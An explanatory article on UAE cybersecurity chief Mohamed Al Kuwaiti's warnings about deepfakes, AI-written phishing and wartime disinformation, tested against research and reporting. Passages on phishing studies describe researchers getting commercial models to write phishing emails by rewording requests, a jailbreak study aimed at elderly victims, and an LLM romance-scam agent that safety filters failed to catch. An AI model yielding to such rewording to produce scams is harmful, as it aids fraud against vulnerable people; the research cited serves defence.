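# Mohamed Al Kuwaiti on deepfakes, AI-enabled fraud and disinformation

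## Who is Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, and what danger does he see in deepfakes?

Mohamed Hamad Al Kuwaiti has been head of cybersecurity for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) since 2020. He also chairs the UAE Cybersecurity Council, the federal body for cybersecurity policy and warnings. He has warned in newspaper articles under his name, in interviews and at conferences that artificial intelligence now lets criminals and propagandists fake faces, voices and messages well enough to fool most people.

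Al Kuwaiti has "legal authority over all aspects pertaining to securing the cyberspace" of the country, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Mohamed Al Kuwaiti*. He took up the post in July 2020, according to Trends Research and Advisory's *H.E Mohammed Hamad Al Kuwaiti*, four months before the Cabinet approved the Council. Whoever holds his post chairs the Council. Its tasks, according to the UAE Government's *UAE Cybersecurity Council*, are to develop a national strategy, help shape cybercrime law and draw up the incident response plan. His background is in state security. He served as a military attaché in Washington, held technical posts at the Ministry of Interior and its counter-terrorism centre, and moved to the National Electronic Security Authority in 2013. He has a doctorate in computer engineering and network security from George Washington University.

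His job also includes promotion. According to the same biography, he is responsible for establishing the UAE as "the world's leading trusted digital hub". In an interview for *How the UAE proactively protects its digital economy* (Ng, 2025), he described the Council's public-awareness work as being "in line with leadership's vision". He is also enthusiastic about AI. *'AI is a new oil'* (Feingold, 2025) quotes him saying those words to a World Economic Forum audience in Dubai. So when he warns residents to be careful, he is also telling foreign companies that the state has the problem in hand and telling the public whom to believe. In November 2026 he spoke at a media forum in Ajman, on a panel titled "Government in the age of the algorithm: who leads the message?" According to Al Bayan's *محمد الكويتي* (2026), he grouped deepfakes and the spreading of rumours with extortion and fraud, and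 mentioned action against more than 200 accounts that he accused of spreading rumours and harming the state. His warnings may still be true, but they are not a neutral risk assessment and need checking against evidence from people who do not work for him.

### Deepfakes, cloned voices, phishing and disinformation

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that it passes for a real person or event. The UAE Government's *AI Guide* (2021), published by the country's National Program for Artificial Intelligence, explains the classic method of swapping one face for another. A program called an encoder processes thousands of pictures of two people and reduces both faces to the features they share. Two other programs, called decoders, each learn to rebuild one person's face from that compressed form. To make the swap, the forger feeds the compressed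 footage of one person into the decoder for the other, which produces the second person's face with the first person's movements.

The guide also describes generative adversarial networks, which train two programs against each other. A generator turns random noise into a picture, and a discriminator tries to distinguish it from real photographs. Both improve with each round, until the generator produces convincing faces of people who do not exist.

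In 2021 a good fake still took a lot of data and repeated training, but much of that obstacle has gone. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), developers have moved to diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, and a forger can now animate a face from a single image. The survey also reports that voice cloning, which uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings, can run in real time on consumer hardware. A caller can therefore hold a live conversation in somebody else's voice.

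Phishing is older than deepfakes and doesn't require them. A phishing message pretends to come from a trusted sender to get someone to open a harmful link or hand over data or money. AI is mostly used to write the message. Disinformation is false content spread deliberately to deceive, while the same content passed on in good faith is usually called misinformation. A single deepfake can serve several of these purposes. For example, a forged clip of a bank's chief executive might persuade an employee to release a payment and also frighten the bank's depositors.

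### The January 2026 article

Al Kuwaiti's fullest statement on the subject is *‘Deepfake’*, published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad on 25 January 2026. Al Kuwaiti (2026) calls deepfakes "one of the most dangerous contemporary digital challenges" and groups their harms by who suffers them.

Individuals come first. A forger can use someone's image or voice to defame or blackmail them, to steal their identity, or to defraud them with a scheme that works on them "both psychologically and financially". For institutions the typical case is a faked senior executive who orders an employee to transfer funds or disclose sensitive data. Al Kuwaiti adds a cost here that people often overlook. Once staff know that such fakes exist, they trust ordinary digital communication less, and the company pays for extra checks and slower decisions even on days when nobody attacks it. He also mentions damage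 to reputation and disruption to supply chains and production. At the level of the national economy he has coordinated campaigns in mind, which might sway public opinion, damage the image of the state, manipulate markets or wear away trust in the media and official institutions. He calls this use of AI a form of "soft digital warfare". (He heads one of the official institutions in question, so on this point he is an interested party.)

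The 2021 guide already used a rougher version of the scheme of person, organisation and nation. But it dealt mainly with reputation and public opinion, and it described offensive fakes as mostly a form of cyberbullying. Al Kuwaiti opens with economic risk and discusses money at every level. He leaves out the guide's page on benign uses, such as synthetic speech for patients who have lost their voices, and its insistence that deepfakes are a tool and neither good nor bad in themselves.

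His argument depends on two claims that he makes in passing, in the paragraph on individuals. The first is that people "often lack the technical tools needed to detect such content". The second is that a falsehood on social media can quickly become an accepted narrative that is "difficult to correct". If employees could tell that a voice was fake, they would hang up, and executive fraud would mostly fail. A forged statement by a finance minister would move prices only until the ministry denied it, if falsehoods were easy to correct.

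Al Kuwaiti does not point out that these claims matter more to some harms than to others. Fraud against a company depends almost entirely on whether the fake is detected. One employee only has to believe the voice until the transfer is made, and it makes no difference whether the public later learns the truth. A campaign to sway opinion depends much more on whether the falsehood is corrected, and it can work without a convincing fake. The 2021 guide describes "shallow fakes", which need no AI, such as a genuine clip slowed down to make the speaker seem unwell or presented with a false date and place.

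The evidence on detection supports him. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, finds that deepfakes are becoming more realistic and harder to identify. Dubai Police, a separate UAE body, reached the same conclusion in a study that The National's *Dubai Police says deepfakes getting harder to detect* (2026) covered in October. One technical reason is that older fakes flickered or warped slightly between frames, which gave examiners clues; according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, diffusion models have largely removed those flaws. The 2021 guide listed odd blinking, sudden changes of lighting and lips out of step with speech as signs to look for, though it already described inspection by eye as slow and unreliable. Someone who still relies on that list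 may now mistake a fake without those signs for a real video.

Al Kuwaiti's claim about debunking is plausible but harder to judge, and he offers no support for it. The same survey cites a study of 27,000 people in 27 countries, in which participants rated AI-generated fake news as more believable and were more willing to share it. This is relevant to how easily a falsehood starts to spread, but the study does not measure what happens after someone debunks it.

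Al Kuwaiti gives no cases or figures in the article. He writes that deepfakes have "contributed to a rise in cyber fraud incidents" but doesn't say how many, where or when. He could have cited the best-known deepfake fraud, which had cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million two years earlier. As an official, he may have reasons not to discuss crimes at home, such as open investigations. Still, readers can't tell which of these harms happen every week and which are mainly possibilities. He presents the blackmail of one person and the manipulation of a national market as if they were equally well established.

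### "Seeing is believing"

In October 2025, at the Gitex technology fair in Dubai, Al Kuwaiti explained why the UAE teaches AI in government schools. Christou quotes him as saying, "It's no longer [a case of] seeing is believing," which the article's headline rewords as *'Seeing isn't believing any more'*. Al Kuwaiti added that people who click on a link or look at a deepfake need enough education to know that it could harm them.

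As a remark about evidence, this goes further than the January article, where the danger is that people will believe fakes. People who have learned to distrust what they see will also doubt genuine footage, so anyone embarrassed by a real recording can call it AI-generated. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* lists it among the harms of convincing deepfakes. Al Kuwaiti doesn't mention it in the article or in his remarks at Gitex. The omission is a little awkward for a government official, because real footage can embarrass governments too. The liar's dividend also complicates his advice, because general suspicion is easy to teach, but people need a way to tell which recordings deserve it.

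### The five-year forecast

In September 2025 he had sounded much more optimistic. At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington, he predicted that in five years AI would help defenders more than it helps criminals, according to Combs's paraphrase in *AI will help cybersecurity experts more than criminals, senior UAE official says*. Al Kuwaiti said early-warning systems will detect attacks before they happen, and "that's where I have great hope in AI".

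He illustrated the point with a zero-day attack, which exploits a software flaw that few people know about and nobody has fixed. The UAE stopped it before it did any damage. But by his own account, the first alert came in a call from a partner company, so the story is better evidence for partnerships than for AI. He also said that "100 per cent security" is possible with the right design and AI. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier study of AI and cybersecurity. According to Trends Research and Advisory's *Trends Study Explores the Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2024), he argued there that a security system built on the premise of zero vulnerabilities would not be enough. The earlier position is more believable, because a fraudster who uses a deepfake, such as a cloned voice, does not need a flaw in the system.

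Strictly speaking, Al Kuwaiti's alarm of January 2026 is compatible with his optimism of September 2025. The January article describes the present, while the September forecast is about 2030. They also concern different kinds of attack. An early-warning system of the sort he praised monitors computers and networks for signs of an intrusion, such as unusual logins or traffic from a suspicious address. A phone call that imitates the finance director's voice produces no such signs, because the employee logs in with her own password and makes a payment she is authorized to make.

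That is also the weakness in combining the two, because his reason for optimism does not apply to the danger he describes in Aletihad. Defenders would need software that recognises the fake itself or software that flags unusual payments. Al Kuwaiti mentions both kinds in a companion piece on fraud, Al Kuwaiti (2025), in *AI between innovation and exploitation*. He also gives the best argument there against relying on the first kind, writing that some fraud tools train continuously to avoid the patterns that security systems recognise. If so, forgers also learn from each improvement in detection. Monitoring payments looks more promising, because even a perfect fake voice does not hide a large transfer to an unfamiliar account, but it protects only money and would not help against blackmail, defamation or a campaign to sway opinion.

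Others in the field thought attackers were ahead at the time. Kemba Walden, president of the Paladin Global Institute, said at another session of the October 2025 meetings in Dubai that adversaries were exploiting AI faster than defenders could adapt. "From my perspective, they are winning," she added, according to Arab News' *‘Time to rethink safety’* (2025). In interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), specialists who police harmful content also said that attackers use generative AI to produce scams and other abuse on a scale that outpaces existing defences. Neither source can refute a prediction about 2030, but they do show how far defenders would have to catch up. Al Kuwaiti named no measure for checking the result.

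His emphasis has since moved closer to that of the January article. At the Hili Forum in September 2026, according to Al Bayan's *محمد الكويتي* (2026), he said that society must be the first line of defence because AI had made it harder to tell whether a state, a group or a lone individual was behind some attacks. Two months later, at the government's annual meetings, he still assigned AI the early detection he had praised in Washington. But Al Bayan's *محمد الكويتي* (2026) reported on 9 November that he put people first and technology second.

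## How do the AI-enabled frauds he describes work?

Al Kuwaiti's January article describes no cases, but a month later he described one in detail at a Ramadan majlis, a gathering for discussion, in Abu Dhabi on preventing drug abuse and protecting families. Two newspaper accounts of the case, Al Hammadi's *Cyber fraud on the rise in UAE* and Gulf Today's *UAE cybersecurity chief warns of social media fraud targeting society* (2026), agree on most of the events, but only Al Hammadi's mentions AI.

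### The fake embassy call

The victim, a 67-year-old retired man, had opened an Instagram account and put some personal details on it. A woman he didn't know asked to connect, they exchanged a few short messages, and she stopped writing. Then somebody else sent him a video that seemed to show a person assaulting her, and demanded Dh150,000 (about $41,000) to make it stop. The man lay awake for several nights. He also got a call from a number that appeared to belong to the UAE embassy in Yemen. The callers said they had left the country and would not interfere, and that he should settle the payment with the people there.

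The victim believed he had spoken to the ambassador, but Al Kuwaiti said the embassy did not exist and the number was false. The real ambassador confirmed that the story was fabricated.

Neither account explains the man's reasoning, but the order of events suggests how each step affected it. His profile gave the criminals a way to reach him and something to talk about. The few messages turned a stranger into someone he slightly knew, so he felt some responsibility for her when the video arrived. They may also have made the matter awkward to raise with his family. Her silence also helped the deception, because the video seemed to explain it. Once he had watched the video, he was focused on stopping the assault and had little attention left for who these people were. The ransom demand then gave him something he could do to try to stop it.

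The embassy call was the cleverest part. A frightened but sensible person would ask the authorities for help, so the criminals used the call to refuse help before the victim could ask. The call also seemed to confirm the story independently.

The man could probably have uncovered the fraud by calling the foreign ministry on a number he had looked up himself, without having to judge whether the video was real. This is more hopeful than the account in the January article, where people are vulnerable because they lack the technical tools to detect fakes.

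It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Al Hammadi reports Al Kuwaiti as saying that the scammers used "advanced tools, including deepfake techniques", but doesn't specify which parts they faked that way. The man hardly knew the woman, so an actor or an old clip of somebody else might have fooled him just as well, and criminals can falsify a caller's number without AI. The case therefore illustrates impersonation fraud well but is weak evidence of what deepfakes add to it.

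The sums are also puzzling. Al Kuwaiti said the gang had gone after more than 13 people and received Dh150,000 in total, the same amount it demanded from this one man. Neither account says he paid, and Gulf Today calls his case "attempted blackmail". If the others faced similar demands, most of them must have paid a fraction or nothing. The same figure may also have been mistakenly used for both the demand and the total when the story was retold.

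### A cloned official and a false crown prince

In November 2025 the UAE's telecoms regulator, the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA), warned of a surge in scam calls from people and recordings claiming to represent the government. The TDRA, which is separate from the Cybersecurity Council, released a video containing a real snippet of a cloned voice imitating an official, according to Al Amir in *Dubai warns of ‘official-looking’ scam calls targeting residents*. Al Amir gives no number of calls or losses, so the size of the surge is unknown.

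These callers rely on official authority from the first sentence, whereas the 67-year-old retired man heard from the false embassy only after the video had frightened him. The regulator advised that genuine government bodies never ask for confidential details by phone, and never call to threaten fines, legal action or the loss of a service. This is a good rule because it doesn't depend on how the caller sounds, so a resident who follows it will hang up even on a perfect voice clone. But it would not have protected the retired man, because the false embassy declined to help him, as a real one might, and neither asked for his data nor threatened him.

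Voice cloning probably matters most when the victim knows the voice. Few residents could recognise a particular official's voice, so a confident stranger might fool them nearly as well as a clone would. An employee who talks to the chief executive every week is a better target for a clone.

In July 2026, AFP reported on a scammer who posed as Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince of Dubai, to defraud Maria, a Filipino domestic worker whose real name the agency withheld. AFP's story, published by BSS as *AI romance scam impersonating Dubai prince ensnares victims* (2026), describes how he met her on a dating site, moved the conversation to a messaging app, wrote to her even while she slept, and then appeared on live video calls with the prince's face. She paid 100,000 pesos ($1,625), a year's savings, for a supposed marriage certificate and a "royal membership card" that he said would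 help her find work in Dubai. When he asked for another 60,000 pesos for a hotel booking, she looked closely at his Facebook page and saw that the account was based in Nigeria.

People who suspect a romance scam have long been able to test it by asking for a video call, but here the call made the lie more convincing, even though the fake was not very good. In a recording that AFP saw, the lips matched the words, but the picture flickered and the voice was not the prince's. Maria could have compared the voice with his many public videos, but she said she felt as if a love spell connected their minds. David Rand of Cornell University told AFP that as live deepfakes improve, it will become "fundamentally impossible" to know whether any remote conversation is real. He may be right about the picture and sound, but Maria found the scammer out through a demand for money and the details of a Facebook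 account, which better video would not have hidden.

Software can also take over the constant messaging. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of the romance-scam business and ran a week-long blinded experiment comparing a language-model agent with human operators. Participants trusted the agent more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, more often than with the humans' requests. Commercial safety filters caught none of the romance-scam conversations. AFP does not report whether a person or a program wrote Maria's messages.

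Most successful scams still don't seem to involve AI or deepfakes. These played a part in 12% of successful scams in a Gallup survey of the United States, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026). Victims may not notice a good fake, so the true share could be higher. Half of the cases involved at least two methods of contact, as did the retired man's and Maria's.

### Phishing written with AI

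In spring 2026, about a month into the Iran war, Al Kuwaiti described a different kind of deception, phishing emails written with AI. Khaleej Times' *Iran ‘weaponises ChatGPT’ as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000* (2026) summarises his remarks on a Sharjah Broadcasting Authority podcast. He said phishing emails used to be easy to spot, but hackers now use AI to write them with near-perfect fluency and often build them around current events. The news makes an email more believable and often gives the reader a reason to hurry; a false government alert is an obvious choice in wartime. A link in the email then installs ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, or a wiper, which erases them permanently.

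After someone clicks, the malware still has to run, get past security software and spread to the servers that hold the data and the backups before it can erase a hospital's records. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Deploys ChatGPT in Growing Cyber Offensive Against UAE, Says Official* quotes Al Kuwaiti as saying that wiper attacks had reached the backup servers of private institutions, which he didn't name. That is hard to reconcile with another remark in the Khaleej Times article, "Our cyber space is 100 per cent secure".

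He named ChatGPT and WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals have sold without the safety limits of ordinary products. In the published quotations, he connects them with malicious code and the search for vulnerabilities, but not with phishing. An attacker who only wants a phishing email has little need for a criminal chatbot. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, got commercial models to write phishing emails by rewording the request and trying again.

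Research supports him on fluency. *SoK* (2025), a survey of work on AI-written phishing, reports that such emails have fewer obvious grammar and spelling errors and use a broader mix of persuasion techniques than emails written by people. Yet four days after the Khaleej Times article, the Council still listed spelling and grammar mistakes among the common signs of phishing, according to Aletihad's *UAE Cyber Security Council* (2026). Mistakes are still a reason for suspicion, but readers of this advice may wrongly conclude that an email without them is safe.

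The best evidence on whether fluent text makes people click comes from a field experiment. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its awareness training. For the personalised AI emails, a program searched the web for each person's address and kept the first five results. Language models then extracted facts about the person, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible sender and composed the message. Other recipients got a personalised email written by a human, or a generic one written by a human or a model.

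About 3.9% of people clicked on the generic emails, 10.0% on those personalised by AI and 24.2% on those personalised by humans. The AI-personalised emails beat the generic ones by a similar margin whether a person or a model had written the generic version, which suggests that fluent prose alone gains an attacker little over a competent template. Personal detail made the difference, and not much was needed, since people with a low to medium amount of public information about them clicked most often.

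The humans did much better than the software, but the software cost about three cents per email. If the same rates held elsewhere, $300 would buy 10,000 personalised emails and about 1,000 clicks. The researchers deliberately used open models on their own machines and did little to optimise the attack. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, expects higher click rates from more powerful models.

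Heiding and colleagues found a much higher rate in a smaller experiment. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups, and 12% clicked on ordinary phishing emails, 54% on emails from human experts, 54% on fully automated AI emails and 56% on AI emails that a human had helped with. AI matched the experts in this experiment but reached less than half the human rate in the university one. The two experiments used different models, with Heiding's team mainly using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two commercial models from 2024. Heiding's groups also had only about 25 people each, so a single click changes a result by roughly four percentage points. And the volunteers had answered flyers and recruitment emails, given their affiliation and field of work, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The 10% figure is therefore a better guide for employers to how many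 unsuspecting staff would click.

A third experiment tested older people, like the man in Al Kuwaiti's story. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 senior volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. One of them, a retired physician of 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The experiment included no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI made the phishing more effective.

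Two surveys suggest that personal detail makes AI-written messages more convincing, though neither measured real clicks. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 Americans rated how suspicious emails looked on a scale of one to five. Real phishing emails scored 4.44, while AI emails that drew on a target's social media posts scored 2.75. The AI emails also looked less suspicious than the harmless ones in the same group (3.11), but those came from the archives of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and may look odd today. Participants saw some of the largest differences in how natural the language was, so fluency also gives AI emails an advantage over the clumsy phishing that many people still receive. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages and found that the most personalised scored 7.6 points out of 100 higher for convincingness than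 the least personalised.

Al Kuwaiti is therefore right that AI has removed a warning sign, but the experiments suggest that easy personalisation is the greater danger. He does not mention it in the published accounts of the podcast. None of the experiments tested his point about current events.

### The claim that AI phishing is behind 90% of breaches

On 11 January 2026, the UAE Cybersecurity Council said in a weekly message for its Cyber Pulse awareness campaign that AI-powered phishing "contributes to more than 90 percent of digital breaches". The message, reported in Aletihad's *UAE Cybersecurity Council underscores importance of raising awareness of AI-driven fraud risks* (2026), gives no source, country or period for the figure and does not explain what counts as contributing to a breach. None of the reports of the claim quotes Al Kuwaiti.

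Outlets describe the 90% figure differently. Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE cyber authority warns of rise in AI-driven online scams* says AI phishing is "linked to" the breaches, while a headline in the Emirati magazine Al Jundi calls 90% of breaches "AI-Driven", a category much broader than phishing. In Ata's *AI is making online scams harder to spot, UAE cyber watchdog says*, the Council says that more than 90% of breaches begin with phishing attempts, whether or not they involve AI. Security companies and agencies have repeated a similar claim for years. The Council probably took this old figure for all phishing and applied it to AI, though nobody has confirmed this.

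In April the Council said that more than 75% of breaches begin with phishing emails or fraudulent messages of any kind, which is lower than the figure for phishing with AI alone. Phishing with AI can hardly be involved in more breaches than phishing as a whole. Rasheed's *UAE alerts public* gives both figures without noting the conflict.

Independent figures are much lower. Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of breaches using data from police forces, incident-response firms and other organisations. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, and people played some part in 62%, as eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports. The 62% is an upper limit on phishing's share, because it includes people who made other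 mistakes as well as those who fell for phishing of any kind. The April figure doesn't fit either, because if 31% of breaches start with a software flaw, at most 69% can start with phishing.

The actual share for phishing is probably far below those limits. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) classes 17% of breaches as social engineering, or attacks that work by deceiving people, although some of the 61% classed as "system intrusion" may also have begun with a phishing message. A separate IBM study of 602 organisations found phishing by voice or text message in 17% of attacks, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, but that figure leaves out phishing by email.

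Verizon's data may not be a fair test of the Council's 90% figure. They come from around the world and end before the Iran war, and the UAE may differ. The study also covers organisations, whereas the Council may be counting hijacked personal accounts, where phishing could well be more common. Estimates also vary by source. Czybik and colleagues cite Barracuda Networks, which sells email security, for a claim that personalised phishing is linked to 66% of breaches. Even that figure is well short of 90%, and it isn't limited to phishing that uses AI.

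AI-powered phishing is difficult to count reliably. An investigator who finds a fluent phishing email usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote it, and the Council has not explained how it told them apart.

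## What has he said about disinformation, before and during the Iran war?

### The newsreader on hacked televisions

On the night of 10 December 2023, people in the UAE who were watching European channels through internet set-top boxes had their programmes interrupted by a message: "We have no choice but to hack to deliver this message to you." An AI-generated newsreader then presented a bulletin on Palestinian women and children in Israeli prisons, with a running count of the dead and wounded. One viewer, who had children in the room, found the same graphic footage on every channel she tried, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE* (2023). The hackers reached viewers without breaking into a national broadcaster. A Dubai security specialist told the newspaper that they had probably compromised the servers of an unlicensed streaming service, which gave them access to all its customers at once.

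Microsoft attributed the hack to Cotton Sandstorm, a group run by Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which posed as an organisation called "For Humanity". Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* reports that For Humanity published videos of itself breaking into three streaming services, and that viewers and news outlets in the UAE, Britain and Canada reported interruptions matching the videos. The match is good evidence that For Humanity carried out the hack, but it doesn't show who was behind the name, and Microsoft presents the link to Cotton Sandstorm as its own assessment. VOA's *Iranian Hackers Interrupt UAE Broadcasts With Deepfake News* reports that Iran's foreign ministry did not immediately answer a request for comment. Neither VOA nor Khaleej Times quotes Al Kuwaiti on the hack.

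Microsoft's *Iran accelerates cyber ops against Israel from chaotic start* (2024) describes this as the first Iranian influence operation the company had detected in which AI was a key component. The operation did not need the AI to deceive anyone. The hackers announced themselves and got their audience through the hack, and the viewers who spoke to Khaleej Times recognised the newsreader as artificial. The AI newsreader's main use was probably to present the bulletin without showing a real person's face.

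### "Stop at you"

According to Ibrahim, in *UAE harnesses AI to combat cybercrimes and misinformation*, Al Kuwaiti told the Arab Media Summit in Dubai in May 2025 that false content spreads fast and leaves a lasting trace online, so the damage is hard to undo. He said social media platforms had taken some measures against terrorism and cybercrime, but removing or correcting misinformation quickly was still a substantial challenge. He asked people to pause before resharing anything unverified and to let misinformation "stop at you".

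This advice can work even if most people ignore it. Suppose each person who shares a rumour leads, on average, 1.2 others to share it, so the rumour grows with every round. If a quarter of the people who would have shared it decide not to, the average falls to 0.9 and the rumour dies out. But the advice only helps when people notice that a claim is unverified, which is less likely with a convincing fake, and it has no effect on automated accounts.

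He also classed spreading rumours "meant to destabilise social trust" (Ibrahim's paraphrase) as cyberterrorism. That definition depends on intent, and an official who sees only a forwarded air-raid warning may struggle to tell whether the sender wanted to cause panic or protect her family.

### How software traces a post, and how it errs

At the same summit, Al Kuwaiti said AI tools can analyse writing patterns and posting behaviour to identify the real source of malicious activity, whether a human or a bot. He did not describe the tools, but the general methods are well known.

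Writing analysis relies on habits that people rarely notice in themselves. A program measures how often a writer uses common words, how long the sentences are, and which misspellings, punctuation marks and emojis recur, then compares this profile with those of other accounts. Behavioural analysis covers timing and connections. Accounts that all appeared in the same week, post around the clock and share the same link within seconds of each other probably have the same operator.

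Both methods mainly link one account to another. To identify the person behind an account, investigators need other evidence, such as a writing sample by a known author or the platform's login records. Even then, they may not learn whom that person works for. Microsoft suspected Iranian sponsorship of a persona that claimed to have leaked data from two American companies in 2023, but without strong forensic evidence it could not rule out that a partner outside Iran ran it.

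Operators can also adapt. In October 2023 Cotton Sandstorm used sockpuppets, or false online personas, that often didn't pass convincingly as Israeli. Microsoft found that within weeks Iranian groups had renamed some of their accounts and changed the profile photos. Operators can now disguise their writing too, by using a language model to rewrite each post in a different style, which weakens the analysis of writing in particular.

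The opposite mistake is to accuse innocent people. A tool might catch 99% of coordinated accounts and wrongly flag 1% of ordinary ones. If a million accounts included 1,000 coordinated ones, the tool would flag 990 of those and 9,990 ordinary ones, so about nine in ten of its suspects would be innocent. A short post also contains too little text for a reliable profile, and people often post similar messages for their own reasons. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports that when Iran attacked Dubai in 2026, many influencers there posted nearly the same message, that the city was safe, and outsiders asked whether somebody was paying them. Software could detect the similarity, but it could not determine from the posts alone whether the influencers were sincere, paid or afraid to write anything else.

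A suspicious pattern does not show that a claim is false, either. Mohammed Saeed Al Shehhi, secretary-general of the National Media Authority, a separate UAE body, said in November 2026 that AI had helped the authorities track false claims and recognise coordinated campaigns during the attacks. Ali reports in *How AI helped the UAE fight fake news during recent attacks* that he also said people must remain responsible for verification. That condition is sensible in the UAE, where police arrested dozens of people over war videos.

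### A false alert and a burning tower

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026, and Iran attacked the Gulf states within hours. During the war, phones in the UAE received a text from "MOI", the initials of the Ministry of Interior, that read "You must report immediately in case of any security incident." The ministry had not sent it and later warned residents not to act on it, according to Salem in *‘Wait for death’*, a CNN report on Iran's psychological warfare.

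Salem does not identify the sender or mention AI, which a one-sentence text doesn't require. The message might have been meant to cause alarm or to flood the emergency lines. People who learn that a seemingly official alert was fake may also hesitate over the next one, which could be a real missile warning. Iranian groups had used the method before. In October 2023, Cotton Sandstorm sent Israelis bulk texts and emails, some with false warnings of attacks on a nuclear facility. Microsoft thinks a message on someone's phone has more effect than posts by fake accounts.

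AI was clearly used in a video of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa, the Dubai skyscraper, and causing a huge explosion. Bram Vandendriessche of the Belgian broadcaster VRT concluded from the cartoonish debris and smoke that someone had made it with a slightly outdated model. But EBU reports that genuine videos of smoke near the tower were circulating at the same time, and that a terminal at Dubai airport had been struck. Viewers would have been wrong either to believe every dramatic clip or to dismiss them all.

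Chatbots were an unreliable way to tell real images from fake ones. After a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, users asked Grok, the AI tool built into X, about a real photograph of the destruction. For hours, Grok's replies described the picture as old and the news reports as a hoax. Journalists instead compared eyewitness videos with satellite images to establish where the school was.

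### What he said during the war

On 1 April 2026 Al Kuwaiti told a telecoms summit that attackers had begun to combine fraud with disinformation and to attack in several stages. Khaleej Times gives no example from the speech, but the combination makes sense because a false report that frightens people also gives a fraudster a pretext for contacting them. On the Sharjah podcast he described AI-written phishing emails about current events, which work this way.

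He also said on the podcast that Iran mostly attacks through proxies. He counted more than 40 groups and sympathisers, who coordinate on the dark web, where they "leak fabricated or stolen data to damage reputations". If leaked data is genuine, the company has to warn the people named in it, but if it is fabricated, the company has to deny it and may be unable to prove the denial without showing its real files. Leakers can also mix the two, using a few authentic documents to make the fabricated ones more believable.

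Some claims also attach a false story to real data. According to Microsoft, Cyber Avengers, another IRGC persona, claimed in October 2023 to have leaked documents from an Israeli power plant, but a different persona had already published them in June 2022. The documents did not show that anyone had broken into the plant in October 2023.

Al Kuwaiti said on the podcast that the use of AI in cyber warfare had previously been "non-existent". This was at most an exaggeration if he meant only malicious code, but it was wrong if he also meant influence operations, because the AI-generated newsreader had already appeared on screens in the UAE in 2023.

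By September 2026 he was treating disinformation as a more serious threat than paralysed systems. In a session on media and "fifth-generation wars" at that year's Arab Media Summit, he said that paralysed systems can be fixed, but that he was more worried about a paralysis of ideas, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026). He meant cyberterrorism that affects people's loyalty, values and customs and spreads misleading ideas that lead to deaths. He proposed promoting national loyalty and strengthening those values. He also mentioned AI tools for replying to rumours, but said a human must stay involved to check that the replies are reliable.

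He has a point about repair, since technicians can restore a server from a backup but can't restore public opinion that way. But loyalty is a poor test for disinformation, because a true report that a bank's systems are down may weaken confidence in the state, while a false report of a victory may strengthen it. Officials who judge content by its effect on loyalty will be tempted to suppress the true report and leave the false one alone.

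Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, made a related argument at the summit. She said that misinformation could become a weapon when combined with AI (Al Shouk, 2026, *Fake news treated as security threat during Iran war, says UAE minister*).

Al Kuwaiti's other remarks that week were mainly about attacks on computers. He told an interviewer that the attacks came online and from the air at the same time and that international law still has no answer to them, according to Euronews' *Every Iranian strike came with a cyberattack, UAE cyber chief says* (2026). Iqbal reports in *UAE's first line of cyber defence is 'the community,' says Al Kuwaiti* that he spoke of attacks on energy, telecoms and aviation in his keynote at GISEC, a cybersecurity fair in Dubai. Neither remark indicates how much disinformation the UAE faced.

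He was more specific at the World Police Summit in Dubai in November. He said attackers had tried to hack surveillance cameras in homes, farms and vehicles, and that some of the footage later circulated on social media to spread fear and suggest widespread security breaches. He also said hackers were using AI to create convincing fake images, video and audio, according to Geo News' *UAE links cyber attacks to more than 40 terrorist groups* (2026). Travellers received fraudulent messages about flight bookings, meant to make them transfer money or change their plans. These messages are a clearer example of fraud that profits from wartime anxiety than anything in the report of his April speech, though Geo News does not connect them with AI.

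The camera footage could deceive people without AI. A real view of someone's farm is harmless in itself, but it falsely suggests that the hackers can see everything. Iranian groups had tried this in Israel. In October 2023 an IRGC persona claimed to have seized the security cameras at Nevatim Air Force Base, but the footage came from a town north of Tel Aviv that has a Nevatim Street. Hackers may also have had a more direct military purpose. Seyoung Jeon, an analyst at the risk firm Dragonfly, told CNN that they seemed to want the cameras to help them find targets and assess missile damage.

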